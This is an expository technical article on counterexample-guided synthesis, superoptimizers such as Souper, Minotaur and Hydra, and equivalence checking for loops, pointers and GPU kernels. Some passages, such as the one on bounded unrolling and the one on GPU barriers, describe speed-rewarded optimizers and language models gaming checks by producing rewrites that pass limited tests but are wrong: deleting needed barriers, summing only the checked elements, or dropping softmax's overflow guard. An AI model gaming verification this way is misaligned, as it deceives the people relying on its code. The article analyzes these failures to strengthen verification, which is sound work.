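Returning 0 is right only for 0 and the powers of two. The program `x & 14` always turns off the last bit, which is right for 0 and the odd numbers. Each counterexample rules out more programs than just the one that led to it. All 16 programs of the form `x & c`, one for each constant c, pass the test input 0. The input 3 rules out 12 of them, and the input 2 rules out the remaining four.

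The number of rounds depends on which operations the synthesizer may use. If it can use a left shift, it could propose `x & (x << 1)` after the third test. That program passes all three tests but is correct for only 11 of the 16 inputs. The solver might then return the input 5, for which the target gives 4 and the candidate gives 0, and the search would need a fourth test.

### Two questions for the solver

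In logical form, the synthesizer has to solve

`∃P ∀x: P(x) = T(x)`

which means that there exists a program P that agrees with the target T on every input x. Solvers are good at finding values that satisfy a formula. They have much more trouble when one unknown has to work for all values of another. CEGIS avoids the difficulty by alternating between two simpler queries, where S is the current set of tests:

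```
Propose:  find P such that P(x) = T(x) for every x in S
Refute:   find x such that P(x) ≠ T(x)
```

To propose a program, the solver holds the test inputs fixed and searches for a program that passes on all of them, and to refute it, the solver holds that program fixed and searches for an input on which it fails. If no program in the search space passes the tests, none is correct, because a correct one would pass. For C code, refinement replaces the condition P(x) = T(x).

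Each counterexample is a new input because the candidate passed all the earlier tests, so the 4-bit search must end within 16 rounds. For a 32-bit input, the same reasoning gives a limit of about four billion rounds, which is too high to be useful in practice. A synthesizer that could write long programs might approach that limit by building a lookup table of the tests and correcting one entry per round. Trying short programs first largely prevents this.

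### From filling holes to choosing instructions

The loop comes from Sketch, a programming language that Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues introduced in 2006 in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*. A programmer writes a plain specification and a separate partial program with holes, marked `??`. To isolate the rightmost 0 bit of a word, for example, the programmer might write

`~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`

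and Sketch fills the holes with 0 and 1. One SAT solver proposes values for the holes and another checks the result. Solar-Lezama and colleagues found that the loop ended after only a few solver calls on real problems. It completed a sketch of the AES cipher in about an hour. Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík (2008), in *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, used the name CEGIS when they extended the loop to concurrent programs.

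In *Synthesis of Loop-free Programs*, Gulwani, Jha and colleagues (2011) removed the need for a partial program. Their tool, Brahma, takes a specification and a list of components, such as one subtraction and one `&`, and the solver finds a way to connect them. It assigns each component the number of the line it occupies, and each input the number of the line that supplies its value. No two components may share a line, and every input must come from an earlier line.

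For the program `x & (x - 1)`, five numbers describe the connections. The rules allow six programs. Two of them are correct, and they differ only in the order of the inputs to `&`. As the number of components increases, the number of possible programs grows exponentially, but the formula's size grows only quadratically.

Gulwani and colleagues tested Brahma on 25 problems from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of bit-manipulation tricks. Brahma's running times ranged from one second to 46 minutes. Sketch failed to finish 9 of the problems within an hour, and AHA, a superoptimizer that enumerates programs, failed to finish 12. But Brahma relies on the user to list enough copies of every component the answer needs.

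One of the 25 problems is the four-operation average, `(a & b) + ((a ^ b) >> 1)`. Gulwani and colleagues suggest that a compiler could use synthesis to replace an average that overflows with a safe one. The synthesizer would need a specification of the true average, because it would reproduce the fault if it took the faulty code as its target.

STOKE finds candidates by random search instead of with a solver, but it benefits from counterexamples in the same way. Schkufza and colleagues report that STOKE needed few failed proofs to produce tests that accurately predicted whether a rewrite would pass the solver, though they don't give a number.

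### Souper: synthesis inside a compiler

Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues (2017), in *Souper*, applied CEGIS to code that LLVM was compiling. Souper examines every instruction that produces an integer and works backwards through the instructions that supply its inputs. It stops at function boundaries, reads from memory, and instructions it has no model for, such as floating-point operations. The resulting fragment has no loops or branches, but Souper records what the surrounding branches imply. For example, it can simplify this code for an unsigned a:

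```
switch (a % 4) {
  case 0: a += 3; break;
  case 1: a += 2; break;
  case 2: a += 1; break;
}
return a & 3;
```

The function always returns 3, but proving this requires knowing which remainder leads to which addition. Souper attaches that information to the point where the branches rejoin.

Souper first tries to replace a fragment with a constant or an existing value. It then tries one new instruction, then two, and runs the CEGIS loop at each size. Its solver query accounts for undefined behavior by treating an ordinary addition and an addition that is not allowed to overflow as different instructions. Souper stores both successes and failures in a database, so it rarely has to solve the same fragment twice.

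Sasnauskas and colleagues used Souper partly to advise compiler developers, giving LLVM's developers ranked lists of missing optimizations in 2014 and 2015. The developers implemented some, and one developer listed seven changes that had resulted directly or indirectly from the work. The researchers had no good way to measure the overall effect.

At Microsoft, Souper found optimizations for 935 of 15,846 code fragments from the Windows kernel. One fragment, `(x | 5) & 4`, always equals 4. The Visual C++ compiler already had many of these optimizations, but the researchers generalized 40 others, verified them with Alive and added them by hand. These additions made the kernel about 0.1% smaller.

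Souper can also change programs automatically during compilation. In this mode, Sasnauskas and colleagues let it insert only constants, because they couldn't reliably predict whether other replacements would help. The results were mixed:

| Measurement | Without Souper | With Souper |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the Clang compiler | 67.2 MB | 64.3 MB |
| Time to build LLVM and Clang, empty database | 13 minutes | 88 minutes |
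| Same build, filled database | 13 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Speed score on SPEC's 2006 integer benchmarks (higher is better) | 36.3 | 36.0 |

Much of the size reduction came from proving that internal checks in Clang could never fail. With those checks disabled, Souper saved only about 600 KB. The smaller Clang ran 2% slower, although replacing a calculation with a constant should not slow a program. The researchers suspected an unlucky interaction with LLVM's other optimizations. CEGIS proved the replacements correct but could not show that they made the whole program faster.

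Correct replacements also exposed faults in other code. When Sasnauskas and colleagues compiled LLVM and Clang with Souper and ran the test suite, 92 of about 17,000 tests failed. Every failing case they inspected executed undefined behavior. They believed this caused the failures but had not confirmed it. They also found that some of LLVM's own passes wrongly introduce undefined behavior, which LLVM's later stages happen not to exploit but Souper does. In another case, a wrong answer from the solver Z3 caused Souper to miscompile a program.

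*PrediPrune* (2025) later described Souper differently, as listing anywhere from a few to several hundred candidates and sending each one to the solver. *PrediPrune* uses machine learning to discard some candidates before they reach the solver. A mistake at that stage can miss an optimization, but it can't make the solver accept a wrong one.

### Vector code and general rules

Souper couldn't handle vector instructions, floating-point arithmetic or memory. *Minotaur* (Liu, Mada and Regehr, 2023) describes a superoptimizer for LLVM that handles all three, with a focus on vector code. A loop in the compression program gzip replaces periods with underscores. LLVM's code for this loop reversed a block of 32 characters, compared each one with a period, and reversed the results. Minotaur removed both reversals, which cut the number of internal processor operations from 13 to three.

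Minotaur enumerates the instructions in a candidate but leaves the constants to the solver, since a single 64-bit constant has 2⁶⁴ possible values. It then queries Z3 for constants that make the candidate correct for every input. Liu and colleagues tried ways of avoiding this query, but none was faster. Mukherjee and Regehr (2024) found the opposite in *Hydra*, where a custom CEGIS loop outperformed Z3's built-in method for filling in constants. The better choice seems to depend on the queries.

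Minotaur sends its candidates to Alive2, which checks refinement in LLVM code. Liu and colleagues had to add descriptions of 165 vector instructions, which they tested against the results of running the instructions on random inputs. The tests quickly found 11 cases in which a description gave the wrong result. In one case, the description of x86's instruction for averaging two vectors was wrong when the sum overflowed.

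On an Intel processor, Minotaur made the benchmarks for GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, 7.3% faster on average. It made SPEC's 2017 benchmarks 1.5% faster, but compiling them with an empty database took 39 hours instead of three minutes. Some programs became slower, because Minotaur evaluates replacements without accounting for interactions between them. Liu and colleagues reported 15 of the missing optimizations to LLVM's developers, who had implemented six by the time of the paper.

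Optimizations found this way are usually too specific to be worth adding to a compiler. Hydra turns them into general rules. Suppose a superoptimizer finds that `(y - 42) * 2048` can be replaced with `(y - 42) << 11` when y isn't 0. Hydra first removes the condition on y and the subtraction, since neither matters, which leaves a rule that replaces `z * 2048` with `z << 11`. It then shrinks the numbers to 4 bits, so that the rule replaces `z * 2` with `z << 1` and the solver runs much faster.

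Next, Hydra replaces the constants with symbols. The rule `z * C = z << D` is wrong for most values of C and D, so Hydra searches for a formula for D and a condition on C. It finds that D must be log₂(C) and that C must be a power of two. Finally, it tries to prove that the rule holds at every width. If it can't, the compiler has to check the width before applying the rule.

Mukherjee and Regehr used SPEC's integer benchmarks to compare Souper's optimizations before and after generalization. The ten most frequently used matched 18,695 times before generalization and 442,860 times after. Hydra also generalized 75% of the specific optimizations they collected from LLVM's issue tracker.

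### Language models propose, a checker refutes

Hydra searches for formulas and conditions mechanically, and it often runs out of time when a rule needs a complicated condition. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, gave this task to a language model. Their system, LPG, starts from a specific optimization such as

`((x ^ 173) & 94) ^ 57 = (x & 94) ^ 53`

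and asks the model for a general rule. Here, the constants 173, 94 and 57 can take any values C₁, C₂ and C₃, provided that the new constant is (C₁ & C₂) ^ C₃. LPG checks the syntax of each proposal, uses Alive2 to test its correctness, and estimates whether it saves time. The model receives feedback from these checks and revises its proposal.

Liao and colleagues compared LPG with Hydra on the 40 cases from Hydra's study and on 62 newer ones. LLVM users reported the newer cases after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers.

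| Cases | Number | Generalized by Hydra | Generalized by LPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Hydra's study | 40 | 23 | 36 |
| Newer, integer | 41 | 12 | 38 |
| Newer, floating-point | 16 | Not supported | 12 |
| Newer, memory | 5 | Not supported | 4 |

Hydra scores lower here on its own cases than the 75% Mukherjee and Regehr reported for the issue tracker, so the two teams may have used different cases, time limits or definitions of success. The newer cases still show a large difference. In one of them, an LLVM maintainer had written, "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold." Liao and colleagues posted LPG's rule, and the maintainer agreed it was correct and general.

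Unlike the solver in CEGIS, a language model may propose a program that fails on an earlier counterexample, so the system should keep every counterexample and test each new proposal on all of them before calling the solver. This testing takes almost no compute. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) addresses the remaining step, in which an agent has to implement the rule in LLVM's own code. A proof of the rule doesn't cover mistakes in that code.

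### When the solver doesn't answer

CEGIS depends on a solver that either finds a counterexample or proves that there is none. If the solver runs out of time, it does neither, and the optimizer has to reject the candidate to stay safe. In Minotaur, Liu and colleagues varied how far the optimizer traced an instruction's inputs backwards, with a limit of one minute per query. Tracing further provided more context and at first led to more optimizations, but beyond six steps the number fell because so many queries timed out. Wide divisions, floating-point arithmetic and memory accesses are particularly hard for the solver.

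Fuzzing can replace the solver. It runs both programs on many random or altered inputs, and any difference it finds is a real counterexample that the optimizer can add to the tests as before. But finding no difference doesn't prove that the programs are equivalent. The faulty signum program that uses `neg` fails on only one 32-bit number, −2,147,483,648, and a million random inputs would have about a one in 4,300 chance of including it. Fuzzers often deliberately try extreme values, which would catch this fault, but they could easily miss one that depends on an ordinary-looking number.

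Enlarging a test suite is easy for an optimizer, because running the target program on any permitted input gives the right answer. The best-known measurements of how much extra tests help come from research on language models that write programs from descriptions. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) created tests for programming contest problems by altering existing inputs and keeping those on which 30 correct solutions agreed. Of the passing solutions they inspected, 62% were wrong when problems had about 12 tests each, compared with 4% when they had about 200, although part of the drop came from removing problems that still had too few tests.

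*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Jiawei Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, about 80-fold. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so roughly one in seven of the solutions that had passed were wrong. A selection of about 16 tests per task exposed nearly as many errors as the full set of more than 700, which fits the finding from STOKE that a few well-chosen tests can reject most wrong programs. Neither of these HumanEval experiments rewarded speed, and a speed reward could have left more wrong programs among those that passed.

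## Proving equivalence for code with loops and memory

The proofs described so far mostly concern code without loops, which runs a limited number of instructions. A loop may run any number of times, so a finite formula can't list the steps of every run. Pointers also make proofs harder, because a write through a pointer may change almost any location in memory.

### Why no checker can settle every case

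Program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. This follows from the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Given any program P, we can build a second program that runs P and then returns 0. The second program is equivalent to `return 0` exactly when P stops, so a checker that was right about every pair could be used to determine whether any given program stops. The argument assumes unlimited memory, but the limits of a real computer help little in practice, since even one kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

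The result rules out a method that works for all pairs, but a particular pair may still have a proof. For some pairs, no one has found a proof either way. Consider a loop that halves n when n is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 when n is odd, and returns 1 once n reaches 1. The claim that this loop is equivalent to `return 1` for every positive whole number is the Collatz conjecture, which has been open since the 1930s. Most rewrites are much easier to judge because they do the target's work in a different order or several steps at a time, and a short argument explains why the results agree. A practical checker looks for such an argument and returns one of three answers: equivalent, different (with a counterexample), or unknown.

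### Unrolling a loop to a fixed limit

The simplest method replaces a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. With a limit of four copies, the loop becomes four nested `if` statements, and the checker ignores any input that would need a fifth pass. A solver can then treat the result like other loop-free code. The proof covers every input if the loop can never exceed the limit, as when a cipher always runs ten rounds and the limit is ten.

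*Practical, low-effort equivalence verification of real code*, by Ramos and Engler, describes a related tool for C functions. The tool follows a finite number of paths through both functions and checks that their outputs match on those paths. Ramos and Engler report that this gives much stronger guarantees than testing, often with less work than writing a single test case.

A speed reward can favor rewrites that are wrong on inputs the checker doesn't cover. Suppose the target adds up an array of numbers, and the checker unrolls the loop four times. A rewrite that adds at most the first four numbers is correct on every input the checker considers, and on long arrays it is far faster than any correct rewrite. The problem is subtler in vector code. If the rewrite handles eight numbers at a time, a check limited to arrays of at most four numbers never enters the rewrite's main loop, so it misses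 any mistake there.

### Invariants that relate two loops

To cover every number of passes, a checker needs an invariant, a statement that is true each time the programs reach a certain point. For equivalence, the invariant relates the variables of one program to those of the other. Here is a small pair of loops, in which the rewrite replaces a multiplication with a running total:

```
Target:   s = 0; i = 0;
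          while (i < n) { s += 5*i; i++; }
Rewrite:  r = 0; j = 0; t = 0;
          while (j < n) { r += t; t += 5; j++; }
```

The invariant is that i = j, s = r and t = 5i at the top of every pass. The proof has three parts:

- At the start, every variable is 0, so the invariant is true.
- If it is true before a pass, both loops continue or both stop, because i = j. If they continue, the target adds 5i to s and the rewrite adds t, which is the same number, to r. Then t becomes 5i + 5, which is 5(i + 1).
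- When the loops stop, s = r, so the answers agree.

None of these parts contains a loop, so an SMT solver can check each one. Together they cover every value of n, and they also hold when unsigned arithmetic wraps around.

Finding the invariant is the hard part. If the checker tried only i = j and s = r as the invariant, the solver would return a counterexample such as i = j = 1 and t = 7, in which the target adds 5 and the rewrite adds 7. No real run reaches that state, so the counterexample shows only that the invariant is too weak, not that the programs differ. A failed loop proof therefore may not supply a new test, unlike a failed proof in CEGIS.

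Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues (2013), in *Data-Driven Equivalence Checking*, took candidate invariants from test runs. In the example, recording the variables on each pass through the loop gives 0, 1, 2, 3 for i and 0, 5, 10, 15 for t, and linear algebra finds the relation t = 5i. Tests can also suggest relations that are false in general, such as n < 10. The solver has to confirm every relation the proof uses, so a bad guess wastes time but can't cause a false accept.

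Churchill, Sharma and colleagues (2017) used both kinds of check in *Sound Loop Superoptimization for Google Native Client*. A bounded check guided their search, and a sound one ensured that the result was correct. Native Client was a system in Chrome for running untrusted machine code safely. The team optimized 13 string functions from Native Client's C library, proved the new versions correct, and measured a median and average speedup of 25% over the code Google shipped.

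### Loops that run at different rates

The 2013 method paired each pass of one loop with one pass of the other. Common optimizations break that pairing. Unrolling and vectorization do the work of several passes in one, and peeling moves a pass outside the loop.

Churchill, Padon and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking*, find the pairing from test runs instead. In their example, the target flips every bit of an array, one 32-bit element per pass. The rewrite flips two elements per pass with a 64-bit operation. If the length is odd, it first flips one element on its own. For an array of five elements, the programs line up as follows:

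| Elements flipped | Passes of the target | Steps of the rewrite | Elements left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The single element | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | One pass of the loop | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | Two passes of the loop | 0 |

The checker finds these matching points with an alignment predicate, a simple equation that holds when two states correspond. Here it holds when both programs are about to process the same address, so two passes of the target correspond to one pass of the rewrite. The invariant at each matching point is that memory is the same in both programs and that the rewrite's remaining length equals the number of elements the target still has to flip.

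The solver must also show that no other combination of paths can occur, such as the target stopping while the rewrite continues. This proof requires that the number of elements left be even. Churchill and colleagues say their method can establish this fact but call it unneeded. Calling it unneeded appears to be a slip, because the rest of the invariant allows a state with one element left, in which the target would flip one element and the rewrite two.

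To find an alignment predicate, the checker tries equations between one register or stack location in each program, with multipliers of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. For each equation, it builds a pairing from some of the test runs and discards it if it doesn't fit the others. If the pairing fits, the checker learns invariants from the runs and removes any that the solver can't prove. If the remaining invariants are enough for a proof, it returns "equivalent". If every equation fails, it returns "unknown". The benchmarks had 182 to 3,318 equations to try, and on average 3.1% of them produced a usable pairing. At least eight worked for every benchmark, so the search doesn't depend on finding one particular equation.

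Churchill and colleagues tested the method on 28 functions from a suite designed to measure how well compilers vectorize loops. For each function, they compared lightly optimized code from gcc with heavily optimized code from gcc and from Clang, giving 56 pairs in total. The checker proved 55 of them equivalent and ran out of time on the other. The median proof took 45 hours of processor time and cost about $0.45 on rented cloud machines. The longest took 1,166 hours of processor time and cost $11.66, though running it on many machines at once cut the elapsed time to 4.6 hours.

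The 98% success rate applies only to about half of the relevant functions. The suite had 156 functions, but 96 were unsuitable because neither compiler vectorized them, and 6 were duplicates. Of the remaining 54, the researchers left out 26 because of function calls, two-dimensional arrays, indirect memory accesses or loop interchange. They also replaced floating-point numbers with integers.

Their most practical result concerns `strlen`, which finds the length of a string. The GNU C library has a hand-written version that checks eight characters at a time. The checker proved it equivalent to a simple loop in 3.3 minutes on one processor core. The fast version may read a few bytes past the end of the string, but these reads are harmless on x86 because they stay within an aligned group of eight bytes, and the processor controls memory access by page, a much larger unit.

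The checker doesn't verify that last step, because it ignores crashes caused by reading a forbidden page. It could therefore accept a version of `strlen` that reads eight characters from any starting position, even though such a read might cross into a forbidden page and crash the program. The definition of equivalence also treats a crash and an endless loop as the same outcome.

This method can't handle some other rewrites because they reorder an unlimited number of writes. The checker's invariants can describe memory that differs at a few listed addresses, but not across a region of unknown size. Tiling a loop may create such a region, with large parts of an array finished in one program and untouched in the other. A Halide schedule tiles loops safely by construction, so an optimizer that needs tiling may do better to restrict the search than to check the result afterwards.

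### What a pointer does to the formula

Massalin's Boolean proofs were hard to apply to code with pointers. A pointer can refer to any memory location, so the formula for a value read through it depends on all of memory. With 32-bit addresses and one-byte locations, a single bit of the result could come from any of about four billion locations.

Modern solvers avoid writing out all these cases by treating memory as an array with one main rule:

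```
read(write(M, p, v), q) = v            if p = q
                          read(M, q)   otherwise
```

Here M is the old memory, and `write(M, p, v)` is the memory after the program stores v at address p. The formula grows with the number of reads and writes in the program rather than with the size of memory. But the solver still has to consider whether p and q are the same address. Two pointers to the same location are aliases, and they can make an innocent rewrite wrong. Suppose the target is

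`*a += *b; *a += *b;`

and the rewrite is `*a += 2 * *b;`, which saves a read and a write. If a and b point to different numbers, both versions add the second number twice. If they point to the same number and it is 1, the target doubles it twice and gives 4, while the rewrite gives 3.

The number of cases grows quickly with the number of addresses. Three addresses give five cases (all different, all equal, or any one of three pairs equal), and ten give 115,975. The loop that the 2019 checker failed to verify for gcc accesses memory ten times per pass. A solver doesn't list the cases one by one, and facts about the program rule out most of them, but whether a proof finishes can still depend on the encoding.

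One remedy is to establish early which addresses differ. *Blackbox equivalence checking of program optimizations* (Churchill, 2019) presents alias relationship mining as a way to help equivalence checkers scale. The technique uses test runs to guess how pointers relate, proves the guesses, and uses them to simplify the formulas. The 2019 checker tried both this encoding and a plain array encoding, each with two solvers, and used the first answer.

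LLVM's intermediate code allows a stronger simplification. Its memory consists of separate blocks, one for each variable or allocation, and each pointer belongs to a particular block. If p points to the variable x, a write through p to the position just after x is undefined, even if another variable y is stored there. A checker may therefore assume that y keeps its value. On an x86 processor, the same write changes y, so a checker for machine code can't make this assumption automatically. STOKE's loop-free validator gained much of its speed by assuming something similar about the stack, and five of the 55 loop proofs also needed stack assumptions.

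### Rewrites that are correct under a condition

The rewrite `*a += 2 * *b` is wrong in general but correct whenever a and b don't overlap. *Conditionally correct superoptimization* (Sharma, 2015) describes a superoptimizer for x86 that looks for rewrites of this kind. It must find both a faster program and a useful condition, then prove that the faster program is equivalent to the original whenever the condition holds, even if the programs contain loops. In experiments, its code was often several times faster than that of production compilers. The comparison somewhat favors the superoptimizer, because a compiler that isn't given the condition must produce code that also works without it.

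An equivalence proof that assumes a condition is only useful if something guarantees the condition. The optimizer can try to prove the condition holds everywhere the program calls the function, which adds no run time but requires access to all the callers. It can also test the condition at run time and use the original code when the test fails. For a loop over two long arrays, a couple of comparisons before the loop can establish in negligible time that the arrays don't overlap.

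For a very short function, the test may add more operations than the rewrite saves. The two-operation average is correct when both 8-bit inputs are below 128, which a program can test with `(a | b) < 128`. The test takes an OR, a comparison and a branch, so the tested version needs five operations where the safe average needs four.

Leaving the condition to the programmer avoids both drawbacks, but the rewrite fails if someone later breaks the condition, as with the averaging function and the new sensor. The 55 loop proofs also depend on such a condition, because the researchers set the checker to assume that pointers to different arrays never overlap.

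### Alive2 and bounded validation of LLVM

Translation validation checks each output of an optimizer against its input, instead of proving the optimizer correct once. A 2026 course page from the University of Washington traces the idea to Pnueli and colleagues in 1998 and its use on gcc to Necula in 2000. It notes that comparing two particular programs is often easier than reasoning about the optimizer's code, but that the check then adds work to every compilation.

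Alive2 applies this to LLVM. It takes a function before and after optimization and either proves refinement or shows inputs that violate it (Lopes and Regehr, *Alive2 Part 1*). To keep the tool automatic, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) made it unroll loops only up to a limit and restricted the time and memory for each check. They say they err on the side of soundness, meaning that Alive2 should never report a correct optimization as wrong. For an optimizer meant to accept only correct rewrites, it matters more to catch the wrong ones, and Alive2 can miss a fault that appears only after more loop iterations than it unrolls.

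That compromise suits the search for compiler bugs. Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's unit tests and reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which LLVM's developers had fixed by the time of the paper. The work also led to eight corrections to LLVM's language manual. *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model* (2021) describes an extension that can validate all of LLVM's memory optimizations within single functions, again up to a bound. The extension uncovered another 21 bugs, 10 of them already fixed. According to *Alive2 Part 2*, a full run over the unit tests takes about 15 hours of processor time, while the 2019 checker needed three times as long for one typical vectorized loop.

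These counts measure bugs found, not the share of code that Alive2 can prove correct. Alive2 doesn't support every feature of LLVM's intermediate code. It approximates unsupported features and looks for faults in the rest, so the absence of a report is weaker than a proof. It also doesn't support optimizations that work across functions, and its documentation warns that it may report false counterexamples for them. For instance, if every caller passes 3 to a function, a compiler may replace the parameter with 3 inside the function. Alive2 would check that function alone and could report an error for an input of 4, even though no caller passes 4.

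LLVM's developers have not cleared the backlog of wrong optimizations. Lobo and colleagues counted 136 in 2026, and Alive2 still regularly finds optimizer bugs, according to the University of Washington's page.

Compiler developers use Alive2 to check changes that someone designed to be correct, and few of these will go wrong only beyond the unrolling limit. We can't assume the same of rewrites found by a search for speed. Minotaur and LPG mostly deal with loop-free fragments, where the unrolling limit doesn't matter and a completed check of supported code covers every input.

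### When the answer is "unknown"

When a checker can't prove equivalence, the safest response is to keep the target, as with any solver timeout, though this can reject good code. The one vectorized loop the 2019 checker couldn't verify came from gcc's standard optimizations and is probably correct.

Another option is to spend more on the proof. Churchill and colleagues allowed up to 30 minutes for each solver query and used whichever of their four combinations of solver and memory encoding finished first. Spending ten dollars on a proof is reasonable for a library function that millions of programs call, but far too much for each of the thousands of candidates in a search. Their public code, *pldi19 equivalence checker*, runs the solver queries on a single core, and they recommend it only for `strlen`, some smaller examples and part of the vectorization suite.

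Equivalence can also be easier to prove if the optimizer recorded the intermediate versions of the program. The checker can then compare each version with the next, and if every pair is equivalent, so are the first and last versions. This needs more solver queries, but each is simpler. It doesn't work for STOKE's searches when they pass through wrong programs, because some consecutive versions then aren't equivalent.

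For the most important code, a person can supply the invariants and let a machine check the proof. Mazzucato et al. use such proofs for s2n-bignum, a cryptographic library written in assembly for ARM and x86. They note that proofs become much harder when they relate two or more runs, as equivalence proofs do. Writing these proofs takes expert time, and a new rewrite may need a new proof.

Accepting the rewrite after tests and a bounded check takes the least work of the ways to keep the speedup, but the rewrite may be wrong on inputs that neither covers. That risk is easiest to justify when a person designed the rewrite and can explain it, and when the program can return to the target if something goes wrong. The winner of a long search is the hardest to justify accepting, since it may be fast only because it mishandles the unchecked inputs.

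## Proving equivalence for parallel GPU code

The proofs described so far compare sequential programs. A GPU kernel runs as thousands of threads, each executing the same code with its own index. The threads are grouped into blocks, and those in a block exchange data through a small, fast shared memory. The hardware may run the threads in almost any order, so a thread that needs another's result has to wait at a barrier, which no thread in the block may pass until all have reached it. If two threads access the same location with no barrier between the accesses, and at least one writes to it, the kernel has a data race, and its result may depend on which access happens first.

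*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of softmax, which divides the exponential of each number by the sum of all the exponentials. Each thread stores one exponential in shared memory, waits at a barrier, then adds them all up. Without the barrier, thread 0 may read slot 1 before thread 1 has filled it.

A barrier takes time and computes nothing, so a speed reward favors deleting it. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) lists the removal of necessary synchronization among common forms of reward hacking. A passing test is weak evidence that the barrier was unnecessary, because two threads of ten instructions each can interleave in 184,756 ways and a test run covers only one. The hardware may also hide the fault. A well-known NVIDIA tutorial on adding up numbers leaves out barriers within a warp, a group of 32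 threads that older GPUs kept in step. NVIDIA later removed that behavior, so unchanged code that had passed its tests became racy.

Some races also occur only under unusual settings. Chatterjee and colleagues show a kernel written by GPT-4.1 in which the first thread of each block handles the numbers left over when the length isn't a multiple of four. They report that several blocks collide on these numbers and that the kernel passed its tests. But there are at most three leftover numbers, and in the printed code each block's starting position for them is offset from the previous block's by the number of threads per block. Blocks can therefore collide only if they have one or two threads, and most kernels use a hundred or more.

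### Checking two threads instead of thousands

Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes GPUVerify, a tool for proving that GPU kernels have no races. If a race-free kernel synchronizes only through barriers, it gives the same result whatever order its threads run in. GPUVerify can therefore analyze a single order, as long as it catches any race. A race involves two threads, so the tool needs to model only two. It leaves their indices, i and j, as unknowns for an SMT solver.

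Suppose each thread t executes `A[t] = A[t+1]` on an array in shared memory. Thread i writes to position i and thread j reads position j + 1, so the solver looks for different threads with i = j + 1. It finds i = 1 and j = 0, which is a race. To fix this, each thread can read the value, wait at a barrier, and then write. According to *GPURepair* (2020), if the two threads belong to the same block, GPUVerify models a barrier by clearing its record of what they have accessed. After the barrier, the threads only write to positions i and j, which are always different. One query covers all 523,776 pairs of threads in a block of 1,024.

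GPUVerify assumes that other threads may have written anything to shared memory. It therefore raises false alarms about kernels whose safety depends on values that other threads stored there, unless someone supplies extra facts by hand. Donaldson and colleagues ran it on all the public GPU benchmark suites they could find. It handled most of the kernels and found several real races, but its running time was unpredictable and could change dramatically with a different solver.

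The argument about order doesn't extend to atomics, which are indivisible memory updates that threads can use to coordinate without barriers. It also fails for tensor cores, hardware units that multiply small matrices, because their instructions synchronize only one warp. *GPUMC* (2025) describes a tool for GPU programs with more complicated memory behavior. The tool took at most six minutes to find the first race in each racy application it examined.

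Freedom from races is also much weaker than equivalence. A kernel that does nothing has no races.

### Equality without rounding

An equivalence checker for GPU kernels needs a looser standard than bit-for-bit equality, because reordering a floating-point sum can change its rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding the two ones together first gives 16,777,218. GPUs sum quickly by giving each thread part of the list and then combining the partial sums, which changes the order. Driscoll and colleagues note that optimized kernels almost never match the original exactly.

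Tests therefore allow a small difference in outputs, but that tolerance can hide mistakes. Driscoll and colleagues give the example of an optimization that leaves out a clipping step. The omission may barely change the test outputs and still make a model less accurate.

The usual solution is to prove that both kernels compute the same formula over the real numbers. This proof needs no tolerance, so the missing clipping step would make it fail. It doesn't cover the rounding error in each kernel, which has to be analyzed separately.

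An equivalence proof that ignores rounding can miss serious faults. Practical versions of softmax subtract the largest input from every input before taking exponentials. This does not change the result over the real numbers, because the common factor cancels. But e⁸⁹ is too large to represent in 32-bit arithmetic, so softmax without the subtraction fails when an input reaches 89. Skipping the subtraction also takes less computation, so an optimizer rewarded for speed could remove it and still obtain a valid proof of equivalence over the real numbers.

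### Running the kernel on symbols

Driscoll and colleagues built Volta, which they describe as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. It reads PTX, the lowest-level language that NVIDIA documents, and runs the two kernels being compared with symbols in place of the input numbers.

Volta runs one thread until it reaches a barrier, then the next. For each memory location, it records which threads have read or written it and which others have not synchronized with them since. A conflicting access by one of those unsynchronized threads is a race. If every thread is waiting but no barrier can open, the kernel is deadlocked. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if this order shows neither fault, no other order does, and every order gives the same formulas. They checked the central step of the proof with Agda, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

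Volta then compares the formulas for each output. For a softmax of two inputs, a and b, let M be the larger. The plain version and the safe version give

```
plain:  e^a / (e^a + e^b)
safe:   e^(a-M) / (e^(a-M) + e^(b-M))
```

Cross-multiplying and expanding gives e^(2a−M) + e^(a+b−M) on both sides, so the two are equal. In general, Volta has to decide whether a sum of the form

`p₁·e^h₁ + p₂·e^h₂ + ... + pₘ·e^hₘ`

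is always zero, where each p and h is a polynomial in the inputs. After it merges terms whose exponents differ only by a constant, the sum is zero everywhere only if every p is zero. To see why, take a single input x and divide the sum by the exponential that grows fastest. As x increases, all the other terms shrink to nothing, so the polynomial that remains must also approach zero, which is impossible unless it is zero. The same argument then applies to the remaining terms.

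This means the comparison finds two such formulas equivalent if and only if they are, though the proof doesn't cover exponentials inside other exponentials. The general-purpose solver Z3 reached no answer on the three FlashAttention kernels in the table, even when given the rule e^x · e^y = e^(x+y).

| Kernels checked | Result | Time per kernel |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's summing tutorial, 7 versions | 4 equivalent, 3 racy | Under 0.01 s |
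| Matrix multiplication tutorial, 7 versions | All equivalent | 121–135 s |
| FlashAttention, 3 versions | All equivalent | 158–163 s |
| Convolution written by a language model | Equivalent | 46 s |
| Matrix multiplication written by Claude Code, 3 versions | All equivalent | 42–53 s |
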